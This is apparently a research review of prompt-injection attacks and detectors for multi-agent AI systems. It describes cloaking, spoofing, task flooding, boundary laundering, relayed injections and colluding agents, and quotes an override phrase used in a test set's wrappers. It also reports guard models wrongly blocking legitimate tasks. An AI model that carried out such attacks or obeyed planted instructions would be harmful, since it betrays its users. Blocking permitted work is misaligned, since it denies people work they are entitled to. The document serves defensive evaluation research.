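A text detector can't identify capability cloaking even in principle, because two agents could publish identical cards and send identical messages while one secretly copies its input elsewhere. Spoofing is similarly hard to detect because a card's wording cannot prove who published it, although a detector may catch errors in a careless copy.

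In task flooding, each request could come from an honest user who forgot a detail, so noticing the attack requires counting the unanswered tasks. A cycle also appears only in the trace, although the request that triggers it may look odd. Forged links and scripts appear in the text, so a detector could catch them, but the detector may need to know the victim's network to recognise an internal address.

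Li and colleagues ran the attacks on the official A2A sample application, adapted to travel, healthcare and finance. Five of the attacks succeeded every time. Cloaking also reduced performance on benign tasks, for example from 96% to 75% in finance. Spoofing succeeded about 82% of the time, but an agent choosing at random would have failed 91% of the time, because only one of the eleven cards was genuine.

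Li and colleagues then placed NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a general-purpose filter, between the user and the application. The success rate fell to between 23% and 48% for request forgery and to between 66% and 73% for cycle overflow. It stayed at 85% or more for flooding and 91% or more for script injection. The script injection result is surprising because scripts are visible in the text, but the way success was measured may explain part of it. They describe the attack as successful once the document reaches the client agent, which is inside the application, so the attack would count as successful even if a filter at the user's end removed the script before it reached the browser.

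### Defences that detect nothing

A defence can also stop attacks without recognising them. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on MultiAgentDojo, their extension of the single-agent benchmark AgentDojo. They divided the tools in each of AgentDojo's four environments among two to four sub-agents and added an orchestrator. The office environment, for example, has separate agents for email, calendar and files. The current AgentDojo has 35 attacker goals, which gives 949 attacked runs per model. Splitting up the tools hardly changed the difficulty, as the five models completed an average of 71.0% of the benign tasks in the original and 71.7% in the extension.

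The defence, CaMeL, splits each agent into two language models. A planning model reads only the trusted request and writes a short program that specifies which tools the agent will call. A second model processes outside data but cannot call tools or change the program. Text on a web page can therefore alter the content of a summary but cannot add a step to the program.

This protection can fail when agents give one another work. In the office assistant, the orchestrator's program might send the email agent the instruction "send this comparison to the colleague", followed by the research agent's summary, which contains the planted text. The email agent treats the whole message as its user's request, so its planning model reads the planted text as a trusted instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that it is possible in any hierarchy of such agents that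 has at least one untrusted tool and lets a parent agent put tool results into its instructions to a child.

Multi-CaMeL, a multi-agent version of CaMeL, splits every assignment into an instruction and a set of data values. When the task is to email a summary, the email agent's planning model receives the instruction "send the provided content to the provided recipient", and the summary is passed separately as data. The program that executes the plans blocks any instruction that contains text derived from a tool.

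| Model | ASR without CaMeL | ASR with CaMeL on each agent | ASR with multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The average of 0.2% represents about nine successful attacks in 4,745 runs, so the last improvement rests on few cases. The explanation for it is more convincing, because Peters-Gill and colleagues traced every remaining success to boundary laundering, which multi-CaMeL rules out by design. In the first column, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help, but the attacks were fixed, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating its score as evidence of general immunity. Flash Lite's low ASR may be partly due to limited ability, since it completed only 28% of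 the benign tasks.

Multi-CaMeL never treats text from tools as instructions, so a subtle injection is no more effective than an obvious one. Its recall as a detector would be zero, because it doesn't check whether text is hostile and therefore flags nothing.

Agents also complete fewer tasks, because harmless text loses the same power. On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, CaMeL on each agent reduced completion by 13.4 points, and multi-CaMeL by a further 0.85. Hostile data can still corrupt the content of a message or influence which of the planned steps the agent takes. CaMeL can also enforce rules about where data may go, but Peters-Gill and colleagues did not use these rules in their experiments.

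An and colleagues' defence, ACI-Sentinel, applies a similar principle less rigidly. After each agent's turn, a language model copies out the passages relevant to the user's question and drops the rest. On programming tasks in AutoGen, a framework for multi-agent systems, it cut the ASR for exfiltration from 54% to 0.2% and for hijacking from 93% to 8%. The ASR for disruption fell only from 96% to 83%, and in another system, AgentVerse, it rose from 60% to 74%. When An and colleagues optimised hijacking attacks against this defence, the ASR in AutoGen rose from 7% to 37%. Attackers can manipulate the language model that selects the passages, unlike the fixed rule in multi-CaMeL.

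### Following one injection through a relay

*Kill-Chain Canaries* (Haochuan Wang, 2026) tests where an attack fails, which an attack success rate (ASR) of zero does not show. Each injection contains a unique token, which Wang searched for at four stages. In the main relay test, agent A reads a poisoned web page and writes a summary to a shared memory, and agent B reads the summary and sends a report. The four stages are exposed (the injection reaches A), persisted (the token is in A's summary), relayed (B reads the token) and executed (the token appears in an outgoing tool call). The table covers runs without a defence in which the same model played both agents.

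| Model | Exposed | Persisted | Relayed | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The injections that were lost all disappeared when agent A wrote its summary. Every run began with a poisoned page, but a detector that reads only the shared memory would have eight injections to find in the GPT-4o-mini runs and apparently none in the 40 Claude runs. The number of positive cases in a benchmark built from agents' messages therefore depends on which model wrote them.

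Wang also planted instructions in PDF files and ran each combination of models three times. With GPT-4o-mini in both roles, the token reached agent B every time, but B never sent it on when the instruction was visible text at the end of the file. When DeepSeek wrote the summary, GPT-4o-mini sent the token in all three runs. Wang suspects that DeepSeek copied the instruction word for word while GPT-4o-mini paraphrased it. Claude Haiku never wrote the token into a summary, but it sent the token in two of three runs when it read a summary by GPT-4o-mini. These results suggest that a model may filter what it writes better than what it reads from another agent, but three runs per combination are too few to establish this.

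The token is an imperfect measure of whether an agent followed the instruction. An attack would count as a failure if the agent sent the attacker a report without the token, and as a success if the agent quoted the token while refusing. Wang checked 22 compromised runs by hand and found no such refusals, although the scenario results list 49 successes.

The entry point made a large difference for DeepSeek, which executed none of 24 injections that Wang had placed in its memory beforehand but all eight that arrived in tool outputs. The position of a detector also matters. In one defence, a second language model checked the agents' outgoing tool queries, but the injections arrived in incoming results. The ASR stayed at 100% for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek in both the relay and tool-output tests. The second model might have recognised those injections if it had read them, so the ASR does not measure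 its ability to detect them.

### Why an ASR is not a detection score

Suppose 100 injections reach a system and 40 succeed when no detector is running. Detector A flags the 60 that the agents would have ignored anyway, and detector B flags the 40 that would have succeeded. A has the higher recall, at 60% compared with 40% for B, but it leaves the ASR at 40%, while B reduces it to zero.

The ASR limits what recall can be, under the generous assumptions that every flag stops the attack and nothing else changes. Let a₀ be the ASR without the detector and a₁ the ASR with it. The detector must have flagged at least a₀ − a₁ of the injections and at most 1 − a₁. If the ASR falls from 40% to 10%, recall could be anywhere between 30% and 90%. For GPT-5.5 in MultiAgentDojo, the ASR is zero without a detector, so it would stay at zero whether a detector flagged every injection or none.

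These assumptions often don't hold in real systems. A flag may only produce a warning, and an agent may behave differently when the same case runs again. If the attacker's goal is disruption, a detector that stops the run might even achieve it, because the user gets no answer.

Precision can't be derived from an ASR either, and most of these suites have few benign runs for estimating false alarms. TAMAS has 100 harmless tasks and MultiAgentDojo has 97, and a detector that interrupted none of 100 tasks could still have a per-task false positive rate of about 3%. The benchmarks' utility scores can't replace a count of false alarms. DeepSeek-R1-32B failed 83% of the harmless TAMAS tasks in Swarm without any detector, so false alarms in those tasks would not lower its score. CaMeL, by contrast, lowers the score by making some harmless tasks fail without raising any alarms.

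## Detection tests on recorded multi-agent runs

Attack success rates do not measure how well a detector works, but researchers can turn the benchmark suites that report them into detection tests. They run the scenarios with and without an attack and record the traces. They then label the traces based on where the attack entered, because differential replay does not work on messages that agents write.

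The tester must also choose whether to score messages, agents or whole traces.

### One pair of runs, three sets of scores

Suppose a tester records the office assistant twice, once with the poisoned supplier page and once with a clean one. Each run has three agents and ten messages. In the attacked run, the research agent sends the email agent three messages that each repeat the planted request, and the email agent obeys. The orchestrator does nothing wrong in either run.

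A detector flags one of the three poisoned messages. In both runs, it also flags the orchestrator's assignment telling the email agent to send something. If the detector flags any message, the agent that wrote it and the run containing it both count as flagged.

| Unit | Positive items | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 3 of 20 | 1/3 = 33% | 2/17 = 12% | 1/3 = 33% |
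| Agent | 2 of 6 | 1/2 = 50% | 2/4 = 50% | 1/3 = 33% |
| Trace | 1 of 2 | 1/1 = 100% | 1/1 = 100% | 1/2 = 50% |

Trace-level recall would still be perfect if the detector had flagged only the orchestrator's legitimate assignment, so a false alarm can count as a correct detection. The detector also misses the email agent, which wrote nothing hostile but caused harm through a tool call.

### Whole runs: the CASPIAN test

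In *CASPIAN*, Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026) compared their own detector with eleven alternatives on whole runs. They took 727 scenarios from TAMAS and ACIArena, 558 with an attack and 169 without. They ran each scenario in four multi-agent frameworks (AutoGen, CrewAI, MetaGPT and LLM Debate), which produced 2,908 traces. The agents ran on GPT-5.4 in the main tests.

CASPIAN monitors how agents influence one another rather than searching for hostile text. After each turn, it estimates how much each agent influences every other agent through messages, shared memory, tools and runtime behaviour, such as token use and delays. One agent influences another if its activity improves predictions of the other's behaviour based on the other's own history. The estimates form a matrix with a row for each sender and a column for each receiver. The matrix's two largest singular values, λ₁ and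 λ₂, measure the strength of the two main patterns of influence. CASPIAN issues a warning when λ₁ rises, λ₁ + λ₂ rises, and λ₂ rises relative to λ₁, which it treats as a sign that influence is reinforcing itself. The warning becomes an alert immediately if a chain of strong links runs through the system. Otherwise, CASPIAN waits for about 1/(1 − λ₂/λ₁) turns and issues an alert only if the warning held for at least half of them. If λ₂ is 80% of λ₁, the wait is about five turns.

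The main metric is recall at a threshold that flags 5% of benign runs. For this metric, CASPIAN scores each run by the strongest sign of spreading influence at any turn. A second metric, the early-detection rate, is the share of attacks that a detector reports within five turns.

| Detector | What it examines | Recall, AutoGen | Early detection, AutoGen | Recall, LLM Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
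| Perplexity | How unusual the wording is | 13.2% | 7.6% | 8.6% |
| PromptGuard 2 | Individual texts | 28.4% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| PromptArmor | Individual texts | 36.1% | 25.1% | 30.4% |
| Language model as judge | One turn | 41.2% | 21.5% | 38.3% |
| Language model as judge | Ten turns | 61.2% | 44.1% | 57.5% |
| Language model as judge | Full trace | 71.3% | not applicable | 68.6% |
| G-Safeguard | Agents and their links | 61.6% | 48.2% | 58.2% |
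| BlindGuard | Agents and their links | 64.5% | 52.1% | 61.2% |
| CASPIAN | Influence through four channels | 86.8% | 79.2% | 84.2% |

PromptGuard 2 caught only 28.4% here, compared with 69.4% of AgentDojo's injections at an FPR of just 1%. The way its scores were combined may explain the gap. It judges one text at a time, and Venkatesh and colleagues do not state how they turned its scores into one score per run. If they took the highest score, a single false alarm would be enough to flag a benign run. To keep the FPR at 5% for runs of 20 messages with independent errors, the filter could then flag only about 0.26% of benign messages.

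Some of the 558 attacks may also contain nothing a text filter could detect, because 150 of them are TAMAS scenarios with Byzantine, colluding or contradicting agents. A filter that missed only these 150 would have a recall of 73%.

The judges' recall on AutoGen rose from 41.2% when given one turn to 71.3% when given the full trace, but a verdict based on the full trace comes only after the run has ended.

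Unlike detectors that read only messages, CASPIAN also uses memory, tool and runtime records. When Venkatesh and colleagues restricted it to messages between agents, its average recall across the four frameworks fell from 79.0% to 61.2%, about the same as that of the graph-based detectors in the table. Much of its lead may therefore come from the additional records.

### How far the CASPIAN figures can be trusted

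Attacks make up 77% of the test runs. At that share, a recall of 86.8% and a false positive rate of 5% give a precision of about 98%. If one run in 100 is an attack, precision falls to about 15%, with nearly six false alarms for every attack caught.

The true FPR at the 5% threshold is uncertain because each framework has only 169 benign runs. The threshold allows eight false alarms, which is consistent with a true FPR between about 2% and 9%. At the same base rate of one in 100, CASPIAN's precision could be between about 9% and 30%.

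The published 95% interval for CASPIAN's recall on AutoGen, 84.0% to 89.6%, does not seem to include uncertainty about the threshold. Its width is exactly what sampling error from the 558 attacks would produce with a fixed threshold. The calculation also resamples individual traces, although ACIArena's 258 attack scenarios come from only eight attacks applied to 69 tasks. Resampling by attack or task would probably widen the interval.

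CASPIAN's overall recall of 84.2% on LLM Debate is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Venkatesh and colleagues also report recall for each benchmark and group of attacks, and none of the six values for LLM Debate exceeds 76.1%. Weighted by the number of attacks, these values average 74%, which also fits the published average of 79.0% across all four frameworks. At 74%, CASPIAN would lead the full-trace judge by between 5 and 6 percentage points instead of almost 16. The same calculation for AutoGen gives 86%, close to the published 86.8%.

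The labels appear to count every attack scenario as positive, even failed ones, whereas CASPIAN measures how influence spreads. In the paper's plots, failed attacks disturb the pattern of influence for only a few turns, and successful ones for longer. Because a run's score comes from its strongest moment, even a brief disturbance can be enough for detection.

That could explain why CASPIAN caught 88.8% of TAMAS's Byzantine, colluding and contradicting attacks on AutoGen, even though colluding agents reached their goal in no more than 13% of cases on average in Kavathekar and colleagues' own tests. Alternatively, agents with rewritten prompts may write longer messages or take more time, which CASPIAN's runtime channel would record. A control with harmlessly rewritten prompts could distinguish the two explanations.

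The early-detection rate comes from CASPIAN's alert rule, not the 5% threshold, so it has no stated false positive rate. In all six groups on LLM Debate, the rule caught more attacks within five turns than the threshold caught in entire runs. For TAMAS's indirect injections and impersonations, the figures were 79.3% and 76.1%. The rule may therefore be flagging more than 5% of benign runs.

One part of the published rule also has no effect. Besides the conditions described above, an alert needs either a sudden change in the pattern of influence or a spread across several channels. Let R be the ratio λ₂/λ₁. A warning already requires R to have risen since the previous turn. The rule calls the change sudden if

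(Rₜ − Rₜ₋₁) / Rₜ₋₁ > Rₜ − Rₜ₋₁

R is below 1 unless the two singular values are nearly equal, so dividing the rise by R makes it larger. Almost every warning passes this check, so the alternative, a spread across channels, never changes the outcome.

Five turns may also be too long. The office assistant could send the user's correspondence on its third turn, and an alert on the fifth would still count as early. In the paper's main text, the five turns start at the injection, but in its appendix they start at the cascade, which may begin later.

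An attack that needs only one handover might not produce a cascade. The email agent is supposed to depend on the research agent's summary, so strong influence between them is normal. Venkatesh and colleagues leave attackers who try to evade such monitoring to future work. They also ran the whole comparison themselves, including the competing detectors, so an independent test on new scenarios would be valuable.

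### Which agent to stop

Besides raising an alarm about a run, CASPIAN identifies the agent where the attack started, the one that passed it on and the one that amplified it most, because an operator needs to know which agent to stop. In successful TAMAS attacks on AutoGen, it identified the starting agent correctly 86.0% of the time, but got all three right only 50.9% of the time.

Other detectors are designed from the start to classify agents. In *G-Safeguard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted attackers who spread misinformation in groups of agents that answer commonsense, general-knowledge and arithmetic questions together. In further tests, the attack came through a tool or a false memory. The researchers varied how densely the agents were connected, recorded the discussions and labelled the attacked agents.

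G-Safeguard converts each message into numbers that represent its meaning. A graph neural network then combines an agent's messages with those of its neighbours and estimates the probability that the agent is under attack. Before the next round, G-Safeguard cuts the outgoing links of every agent it has flagged.

The attack success rate is the share of agents that give a wrong or malicious answer. In chains of GPT-4o-mini agents answering commonsense questions, the rate after three rounds was 45.9% without G-Safeguard and 27.5% with it. But the rate also counts ordinary mistakes. With GPT-4o on arithmetic problems, it fell from 14.2% to 10.8% without any defence, presumably because the agents corrected more errors through discussion than the attackers caused.

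BlindGuard also looks for anomalous agents, using the structure of their communication and numerical representations of their messages. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) write in *INFA-GUARD* that both BlindGuard and G-Safeguard focus on the original attackers and neglect the agents those attackers have compromised.

INFA-GUARD distinguishes attackers, infected agents and benign agents. An agent is infected if nobody attacked it directly, its first response was sound, and a later response shows that the attack succeeded. Infection has to come from a neighbour, so INFA-GUARD rechecks its classification when an agent classified as infected has only benign neighbours.

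INFA-GUARD replaces attackers with a copy of a benign agent and has a language model remove malicious content from infected agents' replies. Zhou and colleagues found that when they dealt only with the attackers, the attack success rate after three rounds was 11% higher in memory attacks and 30% higher in tool attacks than when they treated infected agents too. The table shows the share of GPT-4o-mini agents that misbehaved after three rounds.

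| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-GUARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about commonsense questions | 59.3% | 31.7% | 23.3% |
| False claims about arithmetic problems | 18.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Tool attack | 67.5% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| False memories | 38.3% | 18.0% | 6.1% |

INFA-GUARD's second measure is whether most agents give the right answer or, in tool attacks, resist the attack. Most agents resisted in 98.3% of tool attacks with INFA-GUARD, compared with 33.3% without a defence. Both measures reflect repair as well as detection, so INFA-GUARD's advantage over G-Safeguard could come from finding more compromised agents, repairing them better, or both.

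Such tests can also understate the harm from false alarms. When every agent answers the same question, wrongly cutting off one agent or replacing it with a copy of another does the group little harm. In the office assistant, cutting off the research agent would leave the email agent with nothing to send. Replacing the email agent with a copy of the research agent would remove the mail tool.

One result does hint at this drawback. AgentXposed, another defence that Zhou and colleagues tested, has a mode that expels suspected agents. On arithmetic problems, that mode raised the share of agents with wrong answers from 18.0% to 35.7%, perhaps because it expelled agents that had answered correctly.

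The planted attackers also differ from the prompt injections that most text detectors target, because an agent can argue for a wrong answer without giving any instructions. A detector trained on these discussions may have learned to recognise dissent or poor reasoning, and could perform quite differently on a polite request to forward someone's email.

### Blocked attacks and blocked work

In *MAS-Guard*, Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026) judge a defence by whether attacks reach their goal and whether agents still complete benign tasks. MAS-Guard, developed at Oracle, has two layers. The first inspects user inputs, tool results and proposed tool calls inside each agent. The second checks messages between agents against an Agent Charter, a contract in which the developer states an agent's role, the information it may send or receive, and the capabilities it may use.

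MAS-Guard can let an event through, give the agent feedback, ask the user for confirmation or block the event. Nobody answered the confirmation requests in the tests, so they had the same effect as withholding the action.

When the agents ran on GPT-5.6-Terra, MAS-Guard cut the average attack success rate across six benchmarks from 27.1% to 4.8%, while completion of benign tasks fell only from 50.0% to 48.4%. However, more than half of the attacks come from two single-agent benchmarks. On the four multi-agent benchmarks alone, the weighted average fell from about 14% to 5%, a relative reduction of 64%, compared with 82% across all six.

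Even that average combines different measures of success. In TAMAS, an attack succeeds if a target tool runs or a judge decides that the goal was reached. In AgentLeak, a benchmark of privacy leaks, an attack succeeds if sensitive information appears in any of four monitored channels. OmniLeak, which simulates database and notification agents, scores each attack's severity from 0 to 1.

Kachuee and colleagues also tested the layers separately. These results are especially relevant to messages between agents.

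| Benchmark | No defence | First layer only | First layer and message contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACIArena | 24.0% | 23.8% | 12.0% |
| AgentLeak | 23.1% | 10.2% | 4.4% |
| TAMAS | 7.6% | 5.9% | 2.3% |

On ACIArena, the first layer left the attack success rate almost unchanged, but adding the message contracts halved it. In one TAMAS run, an attacker posing as an e-learning director expanded a quiz task for one student into a request for every student's records. The first layer let the request through, but the contract check blocked it because the task did not justify it.

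A coding agent wrote these contracts with unusually detailed knowledge of the tests, since it had access to each benchmark's documentation and separate development samples. The ACIArena contracts prohibit the benchmark's synthetic credentials, answer tampering and artificial refusals, which closely describe its attacks. For AgentLeak, a program filled in the allowed and forbidden data fields for every case. The results therefore show the benefit of enforcing a suitable contract, but a developer who has to anticipate unknown attacks might achieve less.

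The paper's four matched cases show details that are lost in the averages. In one ACIArena case, an attacker tells a compromised programming agent to put a real person's name in a comment at the top of its code. MAS-Guard blocked messages containing the name and let a clean version through, so the attack failed and the task succeeded. ACI-Sentinel removed everything except the code, but the code still included the comment with the name.

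In a case from Agent Security Bench, a single-agent benchmark, the user asked for a summary of research on quantum computing, and an added instruction was to call a malicious tool. MAS-Guard blocked the whole input, which stopped the attack but also ended the legitimate task. Another defence, ToolSafe, blocked the malicious tool call, but the agent did not return to the summary.

The third case is legitimate delegation. A user asks OmniLeak's agents to look up five employees' departments and email the result to an authorised internal address. MAS-Guard allowed every step. AgentDoG-1.5, a model that judges an agent's recorded actions, blocked the message carrying the database result. The notification agent still sent an email, but wrote that the data were unavailable. A benchmark that checked only whether the email tool ran would have counted the task as completed.

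In the fourth case, a single agent needs to search for the name of the Zodiac killer. The original AgentDoG classified the search as unsafe and blocked it, so the agent gave no answer.

Kachuee and colleagues selected the two benign cases from tasks that MAS-Guard completed and at least one other defence did not, so the cases cannot be used to estimate how often each defence fails. MAS-Guard also blocked legitimate work in a benign AgentLeak case, where it stopped a document request as excessive even though the request contained only authorised fields.

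OmniLeak measures lost work more broadly, using 500 benign or authorised tasks. GPT-5.6-Terra completed 65.2% of them without a defence, 61.6% with MAS-Guard, 40.4% with ToolSafe and 18.6% with AgentDoG. If wrongful blocks caused the whole drop, AgentDoG stopped at least 46.6% of the tasks, though this is not a false positive rate per message.

### What a message-level test would need

A developer choosing a filter for messages between agents needs to know how many hostile messages it catches and how many legitimate assignments it flags. CASPIAN's scores apply to whole runs and MAS-Guard's apply to task outcomes, so neither set of results shows this.

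Recorded runs contain much of the material for a detection test. To check CASPIAN's attributions, Venkatesh and colleagues reconstructed each attack's path from message references, memory operations and tool outputs. Messages along that path are good candidates for positive labels. Unique tokens like those in *Kill-Chain Canaries* could help find these messages, although paraphrasing can remove the tokens.

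INFA-GUARD's labels are close to labels for individual messages, because Zhou and colleagues identify infected agents by judging each agent's reply in each round. But a reply counts as infected if it shows that the attack succeeded, for example by giving the attacker's wrong answer, even if it contains no instruction that could hijack an agent that reads it.

Suitable benign examples would have to include ordinary delegation, such as OmniLeak's orchestrator telling one agent to query a database and another to email the result. Agents debating a quiz question rarely assign one another work. Testers could pair legitimate assignments with identical wording from a poisoned database record, as long as they store each message with its sender, its task and the preceding messages.

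## An audit of one self-built benchmark, record by record

When a test set stores the detector's decision on every text, other people can also check how the published scores were produced. In *CASCADE*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) used such records to audit their own detector and test set. They released the decision on each of 5,000 texts and found that much of the headline result came from their choices about labels, templates and thresholds.

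CASCADE screens text for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that connects agents to outside tools. An attacker who controls an MCP server, the program that provides the tools, can hide instructions in a tool's description or output. Screening this text resembles screening messages between agents, since an agent reads text from a program that someone else may control. However, none of the 5,000 texts is a message that one agent wrote to another during a task, so screening them does not test the screening of inter-agent messages.

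### One run, two sets of scores

CASCADE uses rules to search a text for typical attack phrases, then compares the text's meaning with that of a fixed set of reference texts and combines the results into one score. According to the published rule, CASCADE allows a text that scores below 0.36, denies one that scores 0.49 or higher, and refers anything in between to a human reviewer. In a second configuration, the language model Llama 3 reads some of the referred texts and can change the decision.

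The test set has 3,479 malicious and 1,521 benign texts. Without the language model, CASCADE allowed 1,525 texts, referred 3,424 and denied 51. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş followed a common decision convention, which counts everything except "allow" as a flag. This gives 3,297 true positives, 178 false positives and 182 misses:

- precision = 3,297 / (3,297 + 178) = 94.88%
- recall = 3,297 / 3,479 = 94.77%
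- FPR = 178 / 1,521 = 11.70%

Only 28 of the 51 denied texts were attacks. The table compares the scores when both referrals and denials count as flags with the scores when only denials do. The last column shows precision for traffic with one attack per 100 texts, calculated with the base-rate formula.

| Configuration | What counts as a flag | Recall | FPR | Precision in the test | Precision at 1 attack per 100 |
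|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without Llama 3 | Referral or denial | 94.77% | 11.70% | 94.88% | 7.6% |
| Without Llama 3 | Denial only | 0.80% | 1.51% | 54.90% | 0.5% |
| With Llama 3 | Referral or denial | 94.77% | 11.70% | 94.88% | 7.6% |
| With Llama 3 | Denial only | 42.3% | 4.73% | 95.33% | 8.3% |

The results users would see depend on the reviewer. A perfect reviewer would deny every referred attack and release every referred benign text, giving the whole system a recall of 94.77% and an FPR of 1.51%. A reviewer who approved everything would leave recall at 0.80%. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş did not measure how accurately or quickly people would review the texts.

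The common convention of counting both referrals and denials as flags also hides the effect of Llama 3. The model processed 1,628 texts and changed 1,492 referrals to denials, 1,443 of them for attacks. The headline scores did not change, although the share of texts waiting for a reviewer fell from 68.5% to 38.6%. The model also classified 90 texts as harmless, but a condition elsewhere in the program blocked their release. Releasing them would have removed 57 false positives and added 33 misses.

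The reviewer's workload depends on the base rate too. Attacks make up 70% of the test set, and CASCADE without Llama 3 referred 94% of them to the reviewer, along with 10.2% of the benign texts. At one attack per 100 texts, it would refer about 11% of all traffic, rather than the 68.5% it referred in the test set, and more than 90% of the referred texts would be benign.

### The wrapper reveals the label

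Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş enlarged their test set by placing existing texts inside templates, which they call wrappers. Five wrappers account for 3,281 records, or 65.6% of the total. Four contain an attack phrase of their own, such as "ignore original policy", and appear only around malicious texts. The fifth is neutral and appears only around benign texts.

A program could therefore label two thirds of the test set without reading the wrapped text. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş checked a rule that flags a record only if it begins with one of the four malicious wrappers. It found 72.8% of the attacks with no false positives. Their rule engine, with 93 attack patterns, found 61.1% with a false positive rate of 6.05%.

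They could also measure the wrapper's effect directly, because 98.75% of the wrapped records have an unwrapped copy of the same text elsewhere in the set. This gave 747 benign and 2,493 malicious pairs. The table shows the share of texts flagged by the separate rule engine, by the rule module inside CASCADE, and by all of CASCADE except Llama 3.

| Detector | Benign, alone | Benign, wrapped | Malicious, alone | Malicious, wrapped |
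|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rule engine | 5.8% | 5.8% | 42.6% | 67.6% |
| Rule module inside CASCADE | 6.0% | 100% | 43.6% | 97.8% |
| CASCADE | 21.2% | 3.2% | 86.0% | 98.0% |

Wrapping the same text made CASCADE more accurate on both malicious and benign texts. The higher detection rate is partly genuine, since a malicious wrapper adds a second attack to the text, but the test repeatedly measures how well CASCADE recognises the same four openings. The improvement on benign texts is harder to explain, because CASCADE's rule module flagged every wrapped benign text and later stages cleared almost all of them.

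The aggregate scores therefore depend on how many wrapped records the test set contains. CASCADE flagged 19.9% of unwrapped benign records and 3.2% of wrapped ones, which make up 49% of the benign class. Adding wrapped copies until they made up 90% of that class would have lowered the FPR from 11.7% to about 4.9% without any change to the detector.

Several of the wrappers imitate agent traffic. One describes a chain of a planner, a retriever and an executor, then introduces the wrapped text as the final instruction. In this test set, that opening appears only in attacks, so a classifier trained on the set could learn to flag ordinary handovers between agents.

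*Blocking at the Boundary* (2026), a benchmark of actions that agents are about to take, removes dataset names, file paths and evidence of how a case was built before the case reaches a detector. Hiding each record's label and source in this way would not solve the problem in the CASCADE set, because the clue is in the text itself. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş recommend neutral wrappers for both classes, so that attacks and benign texts have the same opening.

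### Copies, reference texts and doubtful labels

The 5,000 records also include many plain copies, and only 3,649 texts are distinct if capitals and spacing are ignored. No score changed by as much as one percentage point when only one copy of each text was kept, because the copies were about as easy to classify as the rest. But the copies make the sample look larger than it is. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş grouped each text with its copies and wrapped versions and found at most 1,286 independent groups.

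Removing both wrappers and copies leaves 1,255 distinct texts. On these, CASCADE's recall was 85.8% and its false positive rate was 21.1%. If one text in 100 were an attack, its precision would be about 3.9%, roughly half the figure implied by the headline scores.

A subtler problem is that CASCADE compares each input with 561 distinct reference texts, 412 of which appear word for word in the test set. Removing the 609 affected records slightly raised recall, from 94.8% to 94.9%, and lowered the FPR from 11.7% to 9.9%, so the overlap looks harmless.

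However, nine in ten of the affected records have no wrapper, so removing them also removes many of the hardest cases. Among unwrapped attacks, CASCADE caught 92.4% of the 303 that matched a reference text and 83.2% of the 642 that did not. Recognition may have caused this nine-point gap, but so may other differences between the two groups. The gap shows why a single score computed after removing the overlap can be misleading. Among unwrapped benign texts, those that matched a reference text had no lower FPR than the others.

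Some labels are also doubtful. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş inherited them from earlier collections and had no measure of agreement between annotators. They read eight false positives, chosen at random from the 143 that CASCADE raised but the separate rule engine did not. Four were ordinary questions, such as how to repair a cracked pipe. One record labelled benign contained a request for software to hijack a vehicle's controls, followed by text meant to defeat a model's safety rules. They think the detector was right and the label wrong, although the request is closer to a jailbreak than to an outsider's instruction planted in data.

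Eight records are too few to estimate how common such errors are. But the four ordinary questions show that the benign class includes material unlike tool descriptions or agent traffic, so even without the wrappers, the FPR would be a poor estimate of the false positive rate on either.

### Thresholds tuned on the test set

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş developed CASCADE and its thresholds on the same corpus they used for the final test, so the thresholds may suit these texts better than new ones. An earlier version of their paper describes the tuning in two ways, once as using a subset of 500 texts and once as using the whole set. In either case, every text in the test played some part in development.

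Confidence intervals do not correct for this, because they cover only sampling uncertainty. CASCADE's recall may fall on new texts, as it did for Abbasi and colleagues' detector, but the size of the drop is unknown. By contrast, *Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's paper, describes a single threshold for all its benchmarks, chosen on held-out predictions under a limit on the false positive rate.

CASCADE's released code contains four candidate values for the threshold that sends a text to review, and the deployment files select one that the recorded decisions contradict. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş recovered the value of 0.36 from the scores. Two adjustments in the program set many scores to exactly the same numbers, and those clusters show which threshold was active.

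They could not confirm the denial threshold of 0.49 in this way. The program compares both thresholds with the combined score, but the records contain only the score from the comparison with reference texts. For the same reason, finding out how CASCADE would have performed with another threshold would require a new run.

### Decisions that depended on position

The published rule for denying a text worked only at the start of the run. It denied 24 requests, all of them attacks and all among the first 48. Identical texts received different decisions depending on when they arrived. The code includes a calibration component with a warm-up period, which probably explains the change, but the records do not contain the thresholds it supplied. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş could not determine which behaviour they had intended.

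The other 27 denials came from a different part of the program, an output guard meant to inspect what a tool returns. The test set contains no tool responses, so the program gave the guard the first 100 characters of the input instead. The guard denied texts that contained words such as "password", and 23 of the 27 were benign.

The denial-only recall of 0.80% therefore combines two periods. After the first 48 requests, CASCADE without Llama 3 denied at most four of more than 3,400 attacks, or about 0.1%. Sending CASCADE the same requests in a different order would have changed which attacks it denied at the start. The headline scores don't show this because they also count the later referrals as flags.

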